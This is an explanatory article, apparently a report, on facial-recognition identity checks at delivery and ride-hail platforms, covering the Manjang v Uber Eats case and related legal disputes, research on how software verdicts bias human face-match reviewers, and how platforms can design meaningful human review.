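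The parties settled in March 2024, before a 17-day final hearing scheduled for that November, when Uber's witnesses would have faced cross-examination. Moss (2024), in *Uber Eats settles driver's facial recognition discrimination claim*, reports that the parties did not disclose the settlement sum. Manjang was still working for Uber Eats, but according to the EHRC, Uber never fully explained how he had regained access.

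A settlement is neither an admission of discrimination nor confirmation of Uber's account. The claim took two and a half years to reach a settlement, with funding from a regulator and a union. Few couriers could afford to pursue one alone.

### The claims that two unions brought

The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU) announced Manjang's claim in October 2021, along with one by Imran Javaid Raja, a former Uber driver. The Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB) was already backing a claim by a Black driver it did not name. City AM's *Uber strike over 'racist' facial recognition algorithm as case heads to tribunal* dates that claim to 13 August 2021 and reports that the tribunal set a preliminary hearing for 28 February 2022.

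The IWGB's claimant had driven for Uber since 2016. According to the complaint, described in Vice's *Uber Is Being Sued Over Its 'Racist' Facial Recognition Algorithm*, he failed a selfie check and Uber locked his account for 24 hours. Uber closed the account on 14 April 2021 after he failed a second check, without offering him a human check. He then went to Uber's London office, where a staff member allegedly agreed that the selfie matched his profile photo but said he could do nothing.

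If that happened, the employee compared the faces correctly but lacked the authority to act on the result. Uber rejected the union's claims as "completely unfounded". It told The Guardian (*Ex-Uber driver takes legal action over 'racist' face-recognition software*, 2021) that drivers could choose a human check, and that if they chose the software, at least two human experts reviewed the case before any removal. The accounts conflict on whether the driver had that choice, and Uber's statement does not explain what its reviewers saw in his photos.

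#### The "five times" figure

The IWGB said that Uber's software was five times more likely to cause the dismissal of darker-skinned workers. The union based this figure on error rates rather than a count of dismissals, citing a 2019 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for the finding that Microsoft's software made five times as many errors on darker-skinned people.

The MIT research also measured a different task from Uber's check. It tested how often software was wrong about whether the person in a single photo was male or female, whereas Uber's check compares two photos to see whether they show the same person. An algorithm can do one of these tasks well and the other poorly.

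Some news reports presented the MIT results as failure rates for Uber's check or for similar software, including 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 0% for white men. Those results date from 2017, three years before Uber introduced its UK check in 2020. When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, after Microsoft had updated its software, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to about 1.5.

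In its announcement, the ADCU cited NIST's finding that software was 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify African American and Asian faces than white ones. That range is for false matches, in which software mistakes one person for another. In a selfie check, these errors do not lock out rightful account holders.

None of this shows that the dismissals were fair. Even accurate error rates for the software would not show how often couriers were wrongly dismissed, because human reviewers check the software's flags first. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 lighter-skinned couriers and 5 in 1,000 darker-skinned ones. If reviewers catch every mistake, nobody in either group is wrongly dismissed. If they uphold 20% of the false flags against the first group and 40% of those against the second, darker-skinned couriers are ten times as likely to be wrongly dismissed. Only Uber had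 the records to calculate the actual disparity.

The unions' counts of affected workers also don't show how many people passed the checks or how many removals were correct. The IWGB knew of at least 35 other drivers whom Uber had removed after alleged software mistakes. Its larger figure of more than 200 covered everyone it had represented in a year over terminations for any reason, including false customer complaints (Shewan Stevens, 2021, *Uber Faces Legal Action Over 'Racist' Facial Recognition Software*).

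### Drivers who also lost their licences

A private-hire driver in London needs a licence from Transport for London (TfL). Uber must tell TfL when it dismisses a driver, so a driver who fails a selfie check could also lose the right to drive for Uber's competitors. Computer Weekly's *TfL under fire for relying on Uber facial-verification data in licensing decisions* (2021) reports that in March 2021 the ADCU and its associated data trust identified seven drivers who had lost both their jobs and their licences after the check failed to recognise them.

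Another such driver won his appeal on 5 July 2021. He had failed the check while delivering for Uber Eats, but Uber closed both his courier and driver accounts, and TfL revoked his licence without notice for identity fraud. The City of London Magistrates' Court ordered TfL to return the licence and pay his legal costs. According to his solicitor's notes, the court called TfL's decision "perverse and unreasonable" because TfL had relied on Uber's evidence without doing its own investigation.

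In this case, a court came closer to judging a human review than in any other British dispute over a failed face check. But the court judged TfL's decision, not the work of Uber's reviewers, and the record of its reasoning is one side's notes. Neither this ruling nor the decisions in Manjang's case settled what an agent must do with a face-match flag for the process to count as human review. The Amsterdam appeal of 2023 remains the closest guide, although it concerned other kinds of fraud.

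The magistrates' reasoning still applies to a platform's own staff. TfL's staff could have asked for the two photos or spoken to the driver, but they treated Uber's report as proof. A platform agent who treats a software flag as proof makes the same mistake. TfL defended immediate revocation as necessary for passenger safety.

Microsoft, which supplied the software, blamed Uber's reviewers. In April 2021 it told the App Drivers and Couriers Union that it saw no reason to end Uber's licence over "errors in the human review process". It added that Uber had acknowledged the failure and was committed to improving.

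### The Foodinho decision

Italy's data protection authority intervened without waiting for a worker to sue. In November 2024 it fined Foodinho, the Italian company of delivery group Glovo, €5 million and banned it from further processing riders' facial recognition data. The authority began investigating after a rider died in a road accident in 2022 and Foodinho's system then sent a message closing his account.

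Italy's data protection authority found that Foodinho had no valid legal basis for using riders' biometric data to verify their identity. It also found that the company made automated decisions about riders without the safeguards that Article 22 of the GDPR requires, such as the right to human intervention. Better reviewers could have helped with the missing safeguards, but they would not have given the company a legal basis for using the biometric data.

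### Why platforms check faces

Uber introduced the selfie check in London after unauthorised drivers uploaded their photos to other drivers' accounts and picked up passengers on at least 14,000 trips. TfL refused to renew Uber's licence in November 2019 because the app had allowed this. Another fault let drivers whom Uber had dismissed or suspended create new accounts. Passengers in these cars could not know who was driving or whether anyone had checked the driver's background.

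Uber began using facial verification in April 2020 and regained its licence that September, on condition that it could confirm each driver was the licensed person. A TfL director called the check "a step in the right direction" but said it was too early to comment on its effectiveness. Delivery companies have similar reasons to verify faces, because someone can rent or steal an account to work without a background check or the legal right to work. Personnel Today gives both concerns as reasons for Uber's check.

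Deliveroo and Just Eat promised daily checks in 2025 in response to the UK government's concern about account sharing. The number of accounts a platform closes afterwards is a poor measure of whether the checks work, because it includes any rightful holders the platform removed by mistake. Appeal figures can also be misleading. On 1 May 2021, for example, they would have included Manjang as a courier whose complaint Uber had reviewed and rejected.

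The ADCU considered the checks disproportionate. In a March 2021 letter to London's mayor, the union, its data trust and the digital rights group Big Brother Watch cited TfL's evidence that only 21 of 90,000 drivers had shared access to their accounts. This is consistent with the figure of 14,000 trips, because one shared account can produce hundreds of trips, but the small number of drivers matters a great deal for the person who reviews a flag.

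Suppose a platform checks 90,000 drivers once, and the software catches all 21 who share accounts but wrongly rejects 1% of the others. It will flag those 21 and about 900 rightful account holders, so an agent who upholds every flag will be wrong in about 98% of cases. If 5% of the drivers share accounts instead, the software will flag 4,500 sharers and 855 rightful holders, and only about 16% of the flags will be false. A flag is much stronger evidence of account sharing in the second case, so an agent needs to know how common sharing is to judge how much weight to give a flag.

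## What a machine's verdict does to the person checking a face

If software wrongly reports that two photos of a courier show different people, the agent who reviews the flag becomes somewhat more likely to make the same mistake. Psychologists have tested this by showing people pairs of faces labelled "same" or "different", some of them wrongly. The size of the effect varies between experiments. People also make many mistakes when they compare strangers' faces without labels, so an agent who ignores the software can still get the case wrong.

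### How well people match strangers' faces

Most people can recognise a friend even in a bad photo, but comparing two photos of a stranger is much harder. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) puts the usual error rate at 10–20% for good photos, and at more than 30% for photos that vary as much as they do in practice. In most of these tests half the pairs show the same person, so an error rate above 30% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to zero.

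In four experiments reported in *Understanding face matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2022) found that people were better at matching two photos of the same person when the photos looked more alike. A courier's selfie and profile picture can look different for ordinary reasons, such as camera angle, image quality, colour and ageing. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, list these among the things that make people less accurate.

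Checking faces for a living does not reliably make people better at it. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2014 study in which passport officers did no better on average than untrained people. Individual officers' accuracy ranged from 57% to 95%, so the outcome of a case could depend heavily on which officer received it. Mueller and colleagues report similar averages for notaries and supermarket cashiers. In one study, German passport officers beat novices, but officers with more years in the job did worse, so the advantage may have come from their initial training.

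Forensic facial examiners, who are trained to compare faces in detail, and "super-recognisers", who have an unusual natural ability with faces, perform exceptionally well. But examiners may spend weeks or months on a case, so their results are weak evidence of how well an agent would do in a few minutes. A platform that calls its agents "specialists" has not shown that they belong to either group.

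People also find it harder to tell apart faces from ethnic groups they have less experience with, which Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) call the "other-race" effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. This lends some support to Manjang's argument that human checks could also disadvantage Black couriers, though the effect on a given platform depends on who its reviewers are and how well they match different faces.

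#### When impostors are rare

Reviewers are more likely to miss impostors when there are few of them. In a 2014 experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, participants missed about 25% of the pairs showing different people when these made up half the test, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Professionals show the same tendency. It helps rightful account holders, because a reviewer who expects everyone to be genuine will seldom reject them.

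The effect of also showing reviewers a machine's verdict is less clear. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, gave 78 people three sets of 40 face pairs with software advice. The two faces belonged to different people in 50% of the pairs in one set, 10% in another and 5% in the third. This proportion had no significant effect on accuracy, but participants were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatched pairs were rare. The 10% and 5% sets contained only four and two mismatched pairs, so one unusually hard pair could have changed the result.

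Impostors may be rare among all couriers, but a platform agent sees only those the software has flagged. If he believes that nearly all of them are cheating, that belief will bias him against a rightful account holder. None of the experiments described here gave people a queue in which every label read "different".

#### Searching a list of faces

Reviewing the results of a face search is harder still. Carragher and Hancock describe a 2015 study in which commercial software searched a database of millions of faces for the eight most similar to a target. Participants found the target only 45% of the time when he was on the list, and correctly rejected all eight faces at the same rate when he was not. Passport officers who used such software every day also made mistakes on more than half the lists.

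An agent who reviews a search for banned users has a similar task, because he has to compare the courier with her closest lookalikes, who are much harder to tell apart from her than random strangers.

### Sensitivity and response bias

An agent can wrongly uphold a flag because he cannot tell whether the faces match, or because he can tell but needs very little evidence before he answers "different". Psychologists call the ability to tell sensitivity (d′) and the tendency to favor one answer response bias (c), and they measure the two separately.

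Let H be the share of impostors whom a reviewer calls "different", and F the share of rightful holders whom he calls "different". H counts correct answers and F counts wrongful confirmations of a flag. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(85%) is about 1.04 and z(15%) is about −1.04. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 cannot distinguish impostors from rightful holders, and a higher d′ means he distinguishes them better. A c of 0 means he leans towards neither answer, while a negative c means he is more inclined to answer "different".

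Suppose a reviewer working without software calls 85% of impostors and 15% of rightful holders "different." His d′ is about 2.07 and his c is 0. Now suppose seeing a flag moves c to −0.5 and leaves d′ unchanged.

| | No flag shown (c = 0) | Flag shown (c = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Impostors called "different" | 85% | about 94% |
| Rightful holders called "different" | 15% | about 30% |

The reviewer tells faces apart as well as before, but now confirms twice as many flags against rightful account holders. A manager who counts only the impostors caught will think the reviewer has improved.

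People can lean towards "different" without any software. Participants in Carragher and Hancock's first experiment did, with an average c of about −0.36. Together with their average d′, this implies that they rejected roughly a third of the pairs that showed the same person. (Several of these studies count "same" as the positive answer, which reverses the sign of c. The figures here all follow the formula above.)

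### What a false flag does to a reviewer

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, ran three experiments in which people judged pairs of faces that already had a label on the screen. The label was correct for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the other 20%. In all three experiments, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

Kokje and colleagues report that the labels affected even people told to ignore them. An agent may therefore sincerely believe he judged the photos for himself even though the flag influenced his answer. His account of how he decided is weak evidence that the review was independent.

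Fysh and Bindemann's main result combines two kinds of wrong label, "same" on photos of different people and "different" on photos of one person. Only a wrong "different" corresponds to a false flag, so the combined result does not show how much a false flag affects the reviewer.

#### The clearest measurement

Howard and colleagues reported the two kinds of wrong label separately. In May 2019 they gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 pairs of faces and asked how certain they were that each pair showed the same person. They excluded 33 volunteers who had misjudged pairs of celebrities, leaving 343.

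One group saw no labels. The others read that a computer, or another person, had already judged each pair. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labeled "same person" and half saw it labeled "different people", so the researchers could compare their answers on the same photos. The table counts "not sure" as "different", as the researchers did.

| Label on the pair | Photos of one person judged "different" | Photos of two people judged "different" |
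|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 81% |
| "Same person" | 28% | 75% |
| "Different people" | 34% | 83% |

The share of wrongful rejections was 34% after a false flag, 28% with a correct label and 30% with no label. The difference between a false flag and a correct label is statistically significant, but the difference between a false flag and no label is within the margin of error. On these figures, about 30 of every 34 people rejected after a false flag would have been rejected without one, because the photos were hard to match.

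Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed, from 1.39 without labels to 1.38 with the label "different people", while response bias moved from −0.16 to −0.27. Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, but d′ should then have fallen. Howard and colleagues concluded that the volunteers could still tell the faces apart just as well but changed how much evidence they needed to decide.

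The change of 0.11 is much smaller than the 0.5 in the worked example, and would raise wrongful confirmations there from 15% to about 18%, not 30%. The example is meant to show how a flag can do harm without making a reviewer any worse at comparing faces, not to estimate how much harm flags do. The effect could be larger on a platform, because the labels in this experiment were right only half the time and agents may have good reason to trust their software more.

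The label influenced the volunteers about equally whether it came from a computer or a person, even though they were more likely to distrust other people's judgment of faces (18%) than a computer's (8%). A second agent who can see the first agent's verdict is therefore subject to much the same influence as one who can see the software's. This matters for rules like Uber's that require two employees to agree.

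#### When the software is usually right

Carragher and Hancock tested software that people had better reason to trust. They ran five preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data. Participants in the UK judged 84 pairs of faces online by themselves, then another 84 with a line under the question that began "Computer says:" and gave a verdict. For a control group, the line said the computer was offline.

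The verdicts came from a real facial recognition program. It made no mistakes on these photos, so the researchers created false flags by reversing its verdict on the pairs that had come closest to its threshold. A slightly worse program might well have got those pairs wrong.

In the first experiment, 53 people worked with software that they knew was right on 97.6% of pairs. The software wrongly flagged one pair for each person. Accuracy on these pairs was about 5 percentage points lower than when people judged the same pairs alone. In the control group, accuracy rose by about 5 points over the same period, so the two groups' changes differed by about 10 points.

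That estimate comes from only two pairs of photos, because the test had two versions, each with one false flag. On one pair, accuracy fell by 12 points with the false flag and rose by 10 points in the control group. On the other, the two groups hardly differed. The experiment supports Howard and colleagues' finding that false flags increase wrongful rejections, but the size of the increase could be quite different for other photos.

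#### Why flagged couriers are hard for people too

When two photos showed the same person, Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between the software's similarity score and the share of people who answered correctly (0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one). Rightful account holders whom the software scores low are therefore often the ones people struggle to recognise, which makes a human reviewer less useful for catching the software's mistakes.

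Most people misjudged some pairs even without seeing a machine's verdict. On the eight same-person pairs that participants found hardest, only about a third of participants answered correctly when they worked alone. Manjang's dark selfie was a similar case by Uber's account, because human reviewers rejected it without seeing any machine verdict.

The overlap is only partial. The researchers also found pairs near the program's threshold that more than 90% of people judged correctly. In such cases, a human review can keep a courier's account from being terminated if the reviewer trusts their own judgment over the program's.

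#### Mistakes that should have been obvious

Carragher and Hancock's last experiment tested whether reviewers trust their own judgment in easy cases. One group of 38 people received wrong verdicts only on pairs that nearly everyone judges correctly, while another group of 47 received them only on pairs that most people find hard. The software was right on 90.5% of pairs in both groups.

The first group did not end up more accurate than the software, although the researchers had expected it to catch the obvious mistakes. Wrong labels lowered accuracy even on the easy pairs, each of which at least 89% of people had judged correctly without a label. Accuracy fell further on the hard pairs, where people were presumably less sure of themselves.

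These results combine false flags with wrong "same" verdicts, although the reported patterns are similar when the two are separated. For a courier, the results mean that a clear resemblance between her two photos makes the agent more likely to clear her but does not guarantee it.

#### Genuine mistakes by real software

Kokje and colleagues used a program's real mistakes. They ran Facenet, an open-source program, on 200 pairs of male faces, half from a Glasgow database of white faces and half from a database of Arab faces. The program made 14 mistakes, eight of them false flags.

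Seven of those eight false flags were on Arab faces. Each database had 50 pairs of photos that showed the same person, so the program wrongly rejected about 14% of the Arab men and 2% of the white men. The two databases may differ in how the photos were taken, so ethnicity may not explain the whole gap. Almost all the participants lived in Germany, and 88% to 100% of those in each experiment were white. If they also found Arab faces harder to match, they would have had trouble correcting the software where it was wrong most often.

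The published averages do not settle this, because they combine both kinds of wrong verdict and both groups of faces. In the first experiment, 94 students did 19.3% better when the software was right than when it was wrong. In the third, 75 people did 29.2% worse when the software was wrong. These gaps probably overstate the effect of the verdict itself, because the pairs a program gets wrong tend to be harder for people too.

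### Whether it helps to show the score

A platform could show its agents the similarity score so that they can tell a narrow failure from a clear one. The experiments have had mixed results, partly because participants saw the score beside a verdict in some and saw only the score in others.

In Carragher and Hancock's study, 48 people who saw both a verdict and a score did not perform significantly better than those who saw only a verdict. Kokje and colleagues tried the same combination and found an overall improvement of 1.13%, all of it on pairs where the software was right. The score made people more certain of their answers but did not help them notice the software's mistakes.

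Mueller and colleagues showed some people only the score and others only the verdict. In each of their two main experiments, about 55 Londoners judged 160 pairs of male faces, and 16 of these pairs showed different men. The participants judged each pair alone and then again after seeing the software's output. They were about equally accurate with either kind of output, but the two groups used it differently:

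- People who saw only the verdict became readier to answer "same", because most verdicts said "match". They changed their confidence by about as much for borderline scores as for clear ones.
- People who saw the score changed their confidence much less when it was close to the threshold, and they developed less of a bias towards "same".

These results suggest that a score shown alone encourages people to weigh how strong the software's evidence is, while a score beside a verdict mainly makes the verdict more convincing. Mueller's experiments cannot show whether a score would help an agent reject a false flag, because the software in them made no mistakes.

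It also might not always help. The false flags in Carragher and Hancock's experiment had scores just below the threshold, and most of the wrong verdicts in Kokje's were close to it too. But a selfie taken in a dark street may score far below the threshold even though it shows the right courier. An agent who reads a very low score as strong evidence of an impostor would then be more confident in the wrong answer.

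### Which people resist a wrong verdict

Some people use the software's advice much better than others, but it is hard to predict who they are. Carragher and Hancock found no significant relationship between how well people matched faces alone and how much the software improved their results. Mueller and colleagues, however, found that people who were better alone gained more of the improvement available to them, with a correlation of 0.37.

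The evidence on trust also conflicts. Kokje and colleagues report that in a 2024 follow-up by Carragher and others, people who trusted automation more gained more from its advice. But Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between general trust in AI and any measure of performance, possibly because general attitudes to AI matter less than trust in the particular program.

Even if trusting the software improves an agent's average accuracy, it may not help a courier the software has wrongly flagged. When software is nearly always right, people who follow it will score well, even if they don't look at the photos. A platform that selected or trained agents for trust in its software could therefore raise their overall accuracy while making them less likely to correct its mistakes.

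Kokje also reports that the people in the follow-up who equalled or beat the software with its help were already good at matching faces. Her first experiment shows why such a result needs a comparison group. With advice from software of unstated accuracy, 40 of the 94 students scored higher than the software, but 30 did so without advice.

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether he is right. In one of Mueller's experiments, people's estimates of their own unaided accuracy correlated at only 0.34 with their results. An agent who is sure that the selfie shows a stranger may be no better at the task than a colleague who hesitates.

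### Accurate software usually improves the average

The best argument for letting reviewers see the verdict is that good advice makes most people more accurate overall. Carragher and Hancock found this every time they gave people accurate software, and their control groups did not improve. Participants knew the software's accuracy except where noted in the table.

| Software's accuracy | What was different about the group | People alone | People with software |
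|---|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | Saw the verdict only | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6% | Saw the verdict and a score | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 92.9% | Saw the verdict only | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| 92.9% | Did not know the accuracy | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| 90.5% | Wrong only on pairs people find easy | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5% | Wrong only on pairs people find hard | 76.5% | 83.1% |
| 54.8% | Saw the verdict only | 73.9% | 73.6% |
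| 54.8% | Did not know the accuracy | 76.0% | 75.0% |

People's accuracy barely changed when the software was right just 54.8% of the time, even when they had been told only that it would be right on "most" pairs. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable and given it less weight.

No group did as well as its accurate software would have done alone. In the first experiment, people made about 21 mistakes in 84 pairs by themselves and about 14 with the software's advice, while the software made two. People who had the advice rejected many correct verdicts and accepted some wrong ones. Mueller's participants knew that their software had been right more than 99.9% of the time on similar tests, but none of them matched its perfect score.

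A reviewer of account terminations has to find the rightful holders among the people the software has flagged. The average gain in these experiments is a poor measure of how well he does this. A platform might decide from them to remove its reviewers and trust the software if it cared only about the total number of mistakes.

In the opening experiment, a correct "same" verdict raised accuracy by about 14 points, while a correct "different" verdict raised it by only 3. On a platform, a courier whose selfie matches starts work without review, so the agent sees only "different" verdicts. He therefore gets little of the improvement in accuracy, though every false flag still reaches him.

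Relative to changes in the control group, a correct "different" verdict raised accuracy by about 6 points, and a false flag lowered it by about 10. On those figures, showing agents the verdict would improve their average accuracy only if fewer than about 37% of flags were false. That threshold is unreliable because the figure for false flags comes from two pairs of photos. But the share of false flags clearly matters, and it can be very high where few couriers share accounts.

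### From volunteers to platform agents

None of these experiments tested agents who decide whether a platform closes an account. The participants were mostly online workers, students and paid volunteers, and none of them would lose a job over a wrong answer. Carragher and Hancock paid theirs £2.50 each, and many of Kokje's took part for course credit.

People may take more care when a mistake has consequences. Kokje and colleagues cite early evidence that incentives make people less likely to follow wrong advice. But care can only help so much, and Carragher and Hancock point out that many professionals are just average at matching faces, even when they have a reason to do well.

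An agent's incentives may also push him towards upholding the flag. His employer can trace the decision to him if he clears an impostor who then harms a passenger, but if he upholds a false flag, the courier may never appeal and the agent may never learn of his mistake. A platform that counts overrides as errors makes this imbalance worse.

#### Quotas and time pressure

An agent with a daily quota has less time for each pair of faces than experimental participants, who could usually take as long as they liked. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people matched faces less accurately when they had to hurry, and that software helped them most when the pressure was greatest. They also tended to accept the software's wrong labels.

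A manager could read this as a reason to show hurried agents the verdict, because it improves their average accuracy. But the less time agents have to compare the photos, the more they depend on the software whose mistakes they are supposed to catch, so for a courier who has been falsely flagged, it is a reason to give agents more time.

#### Learning that the software is right

Experience with accurate labels can make reviewers less careful. Kokje and colleagues describe part of Fysh and Bindemann's research in which people first completed a round where every label was correct and received feedback on their answers. They then relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when some labels were wrong.

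Platform agents may receive similarly one-sided feedback. An agent who clears an impostor may hear about it when a passenger complains, but is much less likely to hear about a rightful account holder he helped remove. Uber recognised its probable mistake about Manjang's selfie only after he sued. If agents rarely learn when they have wrongly confirmed the software's verdict, the software will look more reliable to them than it is.

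Carragher and Hancock's participants seemed to recognise poor software without any feedback, perhaps because its answers contradicted theirs on pairs they found easy, including many it wrongly labelled "same". Agents who see only flags have fewer chances to notice such mistakes, especially if most false flags involve photos that are hard to match.

#### What else is in the file

Agents often have more to work with than two photos. An agent who can see ten earlier selfies has a better idea of how the courier's face varies, and one who can ask for another photo does not have to guess from a bad one. Participants in the experiments had to judge the photos they were given, and in Carragher and Hancock's tests they could answer only "same" or "different". An agent who has earlier selfies or can request a new photo could therefore do better than the participants did.

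Other information can make a reviewer worse at comparing faces. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people compared the face of an unknown criminal with three possible matches, all of them presumably innocent. They judged a face more similar if they read that the software had found it more similar or that the person had allegedly committed similar crimes before, though this information was randomly assigned.

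In the test with software scores, 74% of participants identified one of the innocent people as the criminal, as did 57% in the test with criminal histories. Some of them would have made this mistake without the extra information, so the percentages do not measure the effect of the bias alone. But they do show how readily people pick someone from a list that does not include the right person.

A note such as "suspected fraud" or "failed a previous check" could affect a platform agent in the same way. If the agent reads the note before looking at the faces, the courier's second false flag becomes harder to overturn than her first.

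## Setting up a review that can change the outcome

A platform can limit a flag's influence by choosing who reviews it, what they see first and what they may do about it. The main official guide to these choices is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority consulted on a draft in March 2025 and published the final version on 23 July. The draft groups its advice under people, technology and design, process, and governance. The final version has the same four parts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

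The authority warns in the draft that its questions are not a checklist, so a platform can't prove a review is meaningful by ticking them off. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) acknowledges that the final guidance also leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when its effects are significant.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax office, which had reported human involvement for more than three quarters of its 100-plus selection tools. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority told the office to assess whether that involvement was meaningful. A platform that says a person reviews every flag should expect the same request.

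### Who reviews, and how the platform tests them

A platform can assign flags to its ordinary support staff, train those staff, or choose people who do well on a face-matching test. The evidence favours choosing by test. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, years in the job did not predict accuracy, probably in part because officers rarely find out whether they were right. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* puts the gain from training courses lasting hours or days at around 6%, or nothing at all, which is much smaller than the differences between people.

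The test should use pairs with known answers and photos like those on the platform, including dark selfies and old profile pictures. Rightful holders rejected and impostors missed should be scored separately, because if 80% of the pairs show impostors, a candidate who answers "different" every time gets 80% right overall. The platform will lose some applicants by testing them, and it has to find people who will let it use their photos.

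Agents also need to know how the software goes wrong. The draft suggests asking them how often it makes mistakes, which groups it flags more often, and how its output changes when the input changes. If nobody has both skills, people who are good at comparing faces can work with a colleague who understands the software.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of consultation responses, reports that some respondents objected that nobody can meaningfully review an algorithm whose workings people cannot understand. They gave the example of machine learning, which face recognition uses. But the objection is weaker for a face check than for a credit score, because an agent can compare the two faces without knowing how the software calculated its answer.

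The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends occasionally giving agents cases with deliberately wrong output during their normal work to see whether they notice. It also warns that monitoring can make people less willing to challenge the algorithm. A platform would do better to use these planted cases for feedback, which the passport officers lacked, than for discipline.

### What the reviewer sees first

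The first thing a reviewer sees can become the reference point for everything after it, an effect called anchoring. One example in the draft is the label "potential fraudster". A risk score in red can also imply guilt before the reviewer has examined anything, according to the draft. A face review should therefore open with the two photos at full size, without a queue title such as "account sharing" or any mention of earlier flags. This requires little more than redesigning the screen.

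The platform then has to decide when the agent learns what the software or a colleague concluded. There are four main arrangements.

#### The flag comes first

Showing the agent the facial recognition flag alongside the photos is the cheapest option, but it exposes the agent to the bias that Fysh and Bindemann, and Howard and colleagues, measured in volunteers.

#### The reviewer answers before seeing the flag

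The agent chooses "same", "different" or "cannot tell", and the system saves his answer before showing him the flag and the score. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* describes three preregistered experiments that compared early with late advice. Some participants saw the software's advice beside the faces from the start. Others saw it only if they asked for it, or if their first decision contradicted it.

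An answer the agent saves before the flag appears cannot have been influenced by the flag, whatever the effect on average accuracy. It also gives the platform a record of the agent's own judgment.

On a platform, though, an agent whose queue contains only failed selfie checks knows what the software concluded before he opens the case. The draft's remedy is to mix in random people whom the algorithm did not select. If half the pairs come from selfies that passed, the agent can no longer guess the software's conclusion from the queue. Adding 1,000 such pairs a day, at a minute each, means paying for nearly 17 more hours of work daily and showing agents the faces of couriers whom nobody suspects.

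The platform needs a rule for agents who change their answer after the reveal, or the flag will still influence the decision. It could keep both answers, require a reason for the change, and send the case to a second agent whenever "same" becomes "different".

#### Two reviewers who see each other's answers

The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that a second agent who opens a case marked "confirmed by colleague" is in much the same position as one who sees a flag.

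Having reviewers discuss a case may work better. *Let's talk about faces* reports an earlier finding by Dowsett and Burton that working in pairs improved performance, but only for people who were poor at matching faces alone. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Dowsett and Burton also varied whether an experimenter was present when people worked alone, because being watched might explain such a gain. The result suggests pairing weak reviewers with strong ones, though a platform would gain more by not assigning flags to weak reviewers at all.

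#### Two reviewers who do not

Two agents who answer separately can't copy each other. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining several decisions by the same person improves accuracy, which suggests that some mistakes are lapses that another judgement can correct. Two different people should correct at least as many, since they also have different habits, but they will still share any mistake caused by the photo.

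| Arrangement | What researchers have tested on volunteers | What is inferred for platforms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag shown first | Wrong labels increase mistakes | Agents are affected too, perhaps more strongly | More wrongful terminations |
| Judgement before the flag | Late or optional advice against advice shown from the start | Fewer false flags upheld, if the queue is mixed | Extra comparisons and an extra step |
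| Two reviewers, answers visible | Another person's answer influences the next; working together helped weaker people | The second agent will often follow the first | Up to twice the staff time for little independence |
| Two reviewers, answers hidden | Combining one person's repeated answers improves accuracy | Two agents catch each other's lapses but share the photo's faults | Twice the staff time, and a rule for disagreements |

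A sensible compromise is to have one agent judge the photos before seeing the flag. If that agent's answer would uphold the flag, a second agent judges the photos without seeing the flag or the first answer. The platform then pays for two people only when somebody may lose an account. If the two disagree, the platform should ask for more evidence, because a third opinion on the same photos may only repeat one of the first two.

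### What evidence the reviewer gets beyond the two photos

A second reviewer can catch something the first one missed, but will need new evidence if the photo itself is bad. When a selfie is too dark to show the shape of a courier's eyes, no reviewer can see it, which may be why three reviewers did not help Manjang.

Respondents told the Dutch authority that people focus on the information in front of them and overlook what is missing. The case screen could counter this with a plain note such as "profile photo taken in 2020" or "no daylight selfie on file".

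In the draft's example of how extra information can help, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Four kinds of evidence can do the same for a face check, though none is an exact equivalent of the appointment. The face-matching experiments did not test them, so their value is inferred.

A fresh photo in better light is the easiest additional evidence to obtain. It mainly gives the reviewer a better reference for judging the flagged selfie. If it matches the profile picture, that proves only that the account holder has the phone now, and someone who rents out her account could also take the photo. The request reduces privacy by giving the platform another facial image, which it should delete when the case closes. If software also compares the photo, that is further biometric processing, and the platform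 needs a legal basis for it.

On a live video call, the agent can ask the courier to turn her head, take off her glasses or move under a lamp. He sees far more of her face than a photo shows, but again only as she looks now. A call is the most intrusive of the four checks because it can reveal her home, her family and her voice. The platform can make it less intrusive by letting her call from the street and by not recording. She also has to be free to answer, and the platform needs staff who speak her language.

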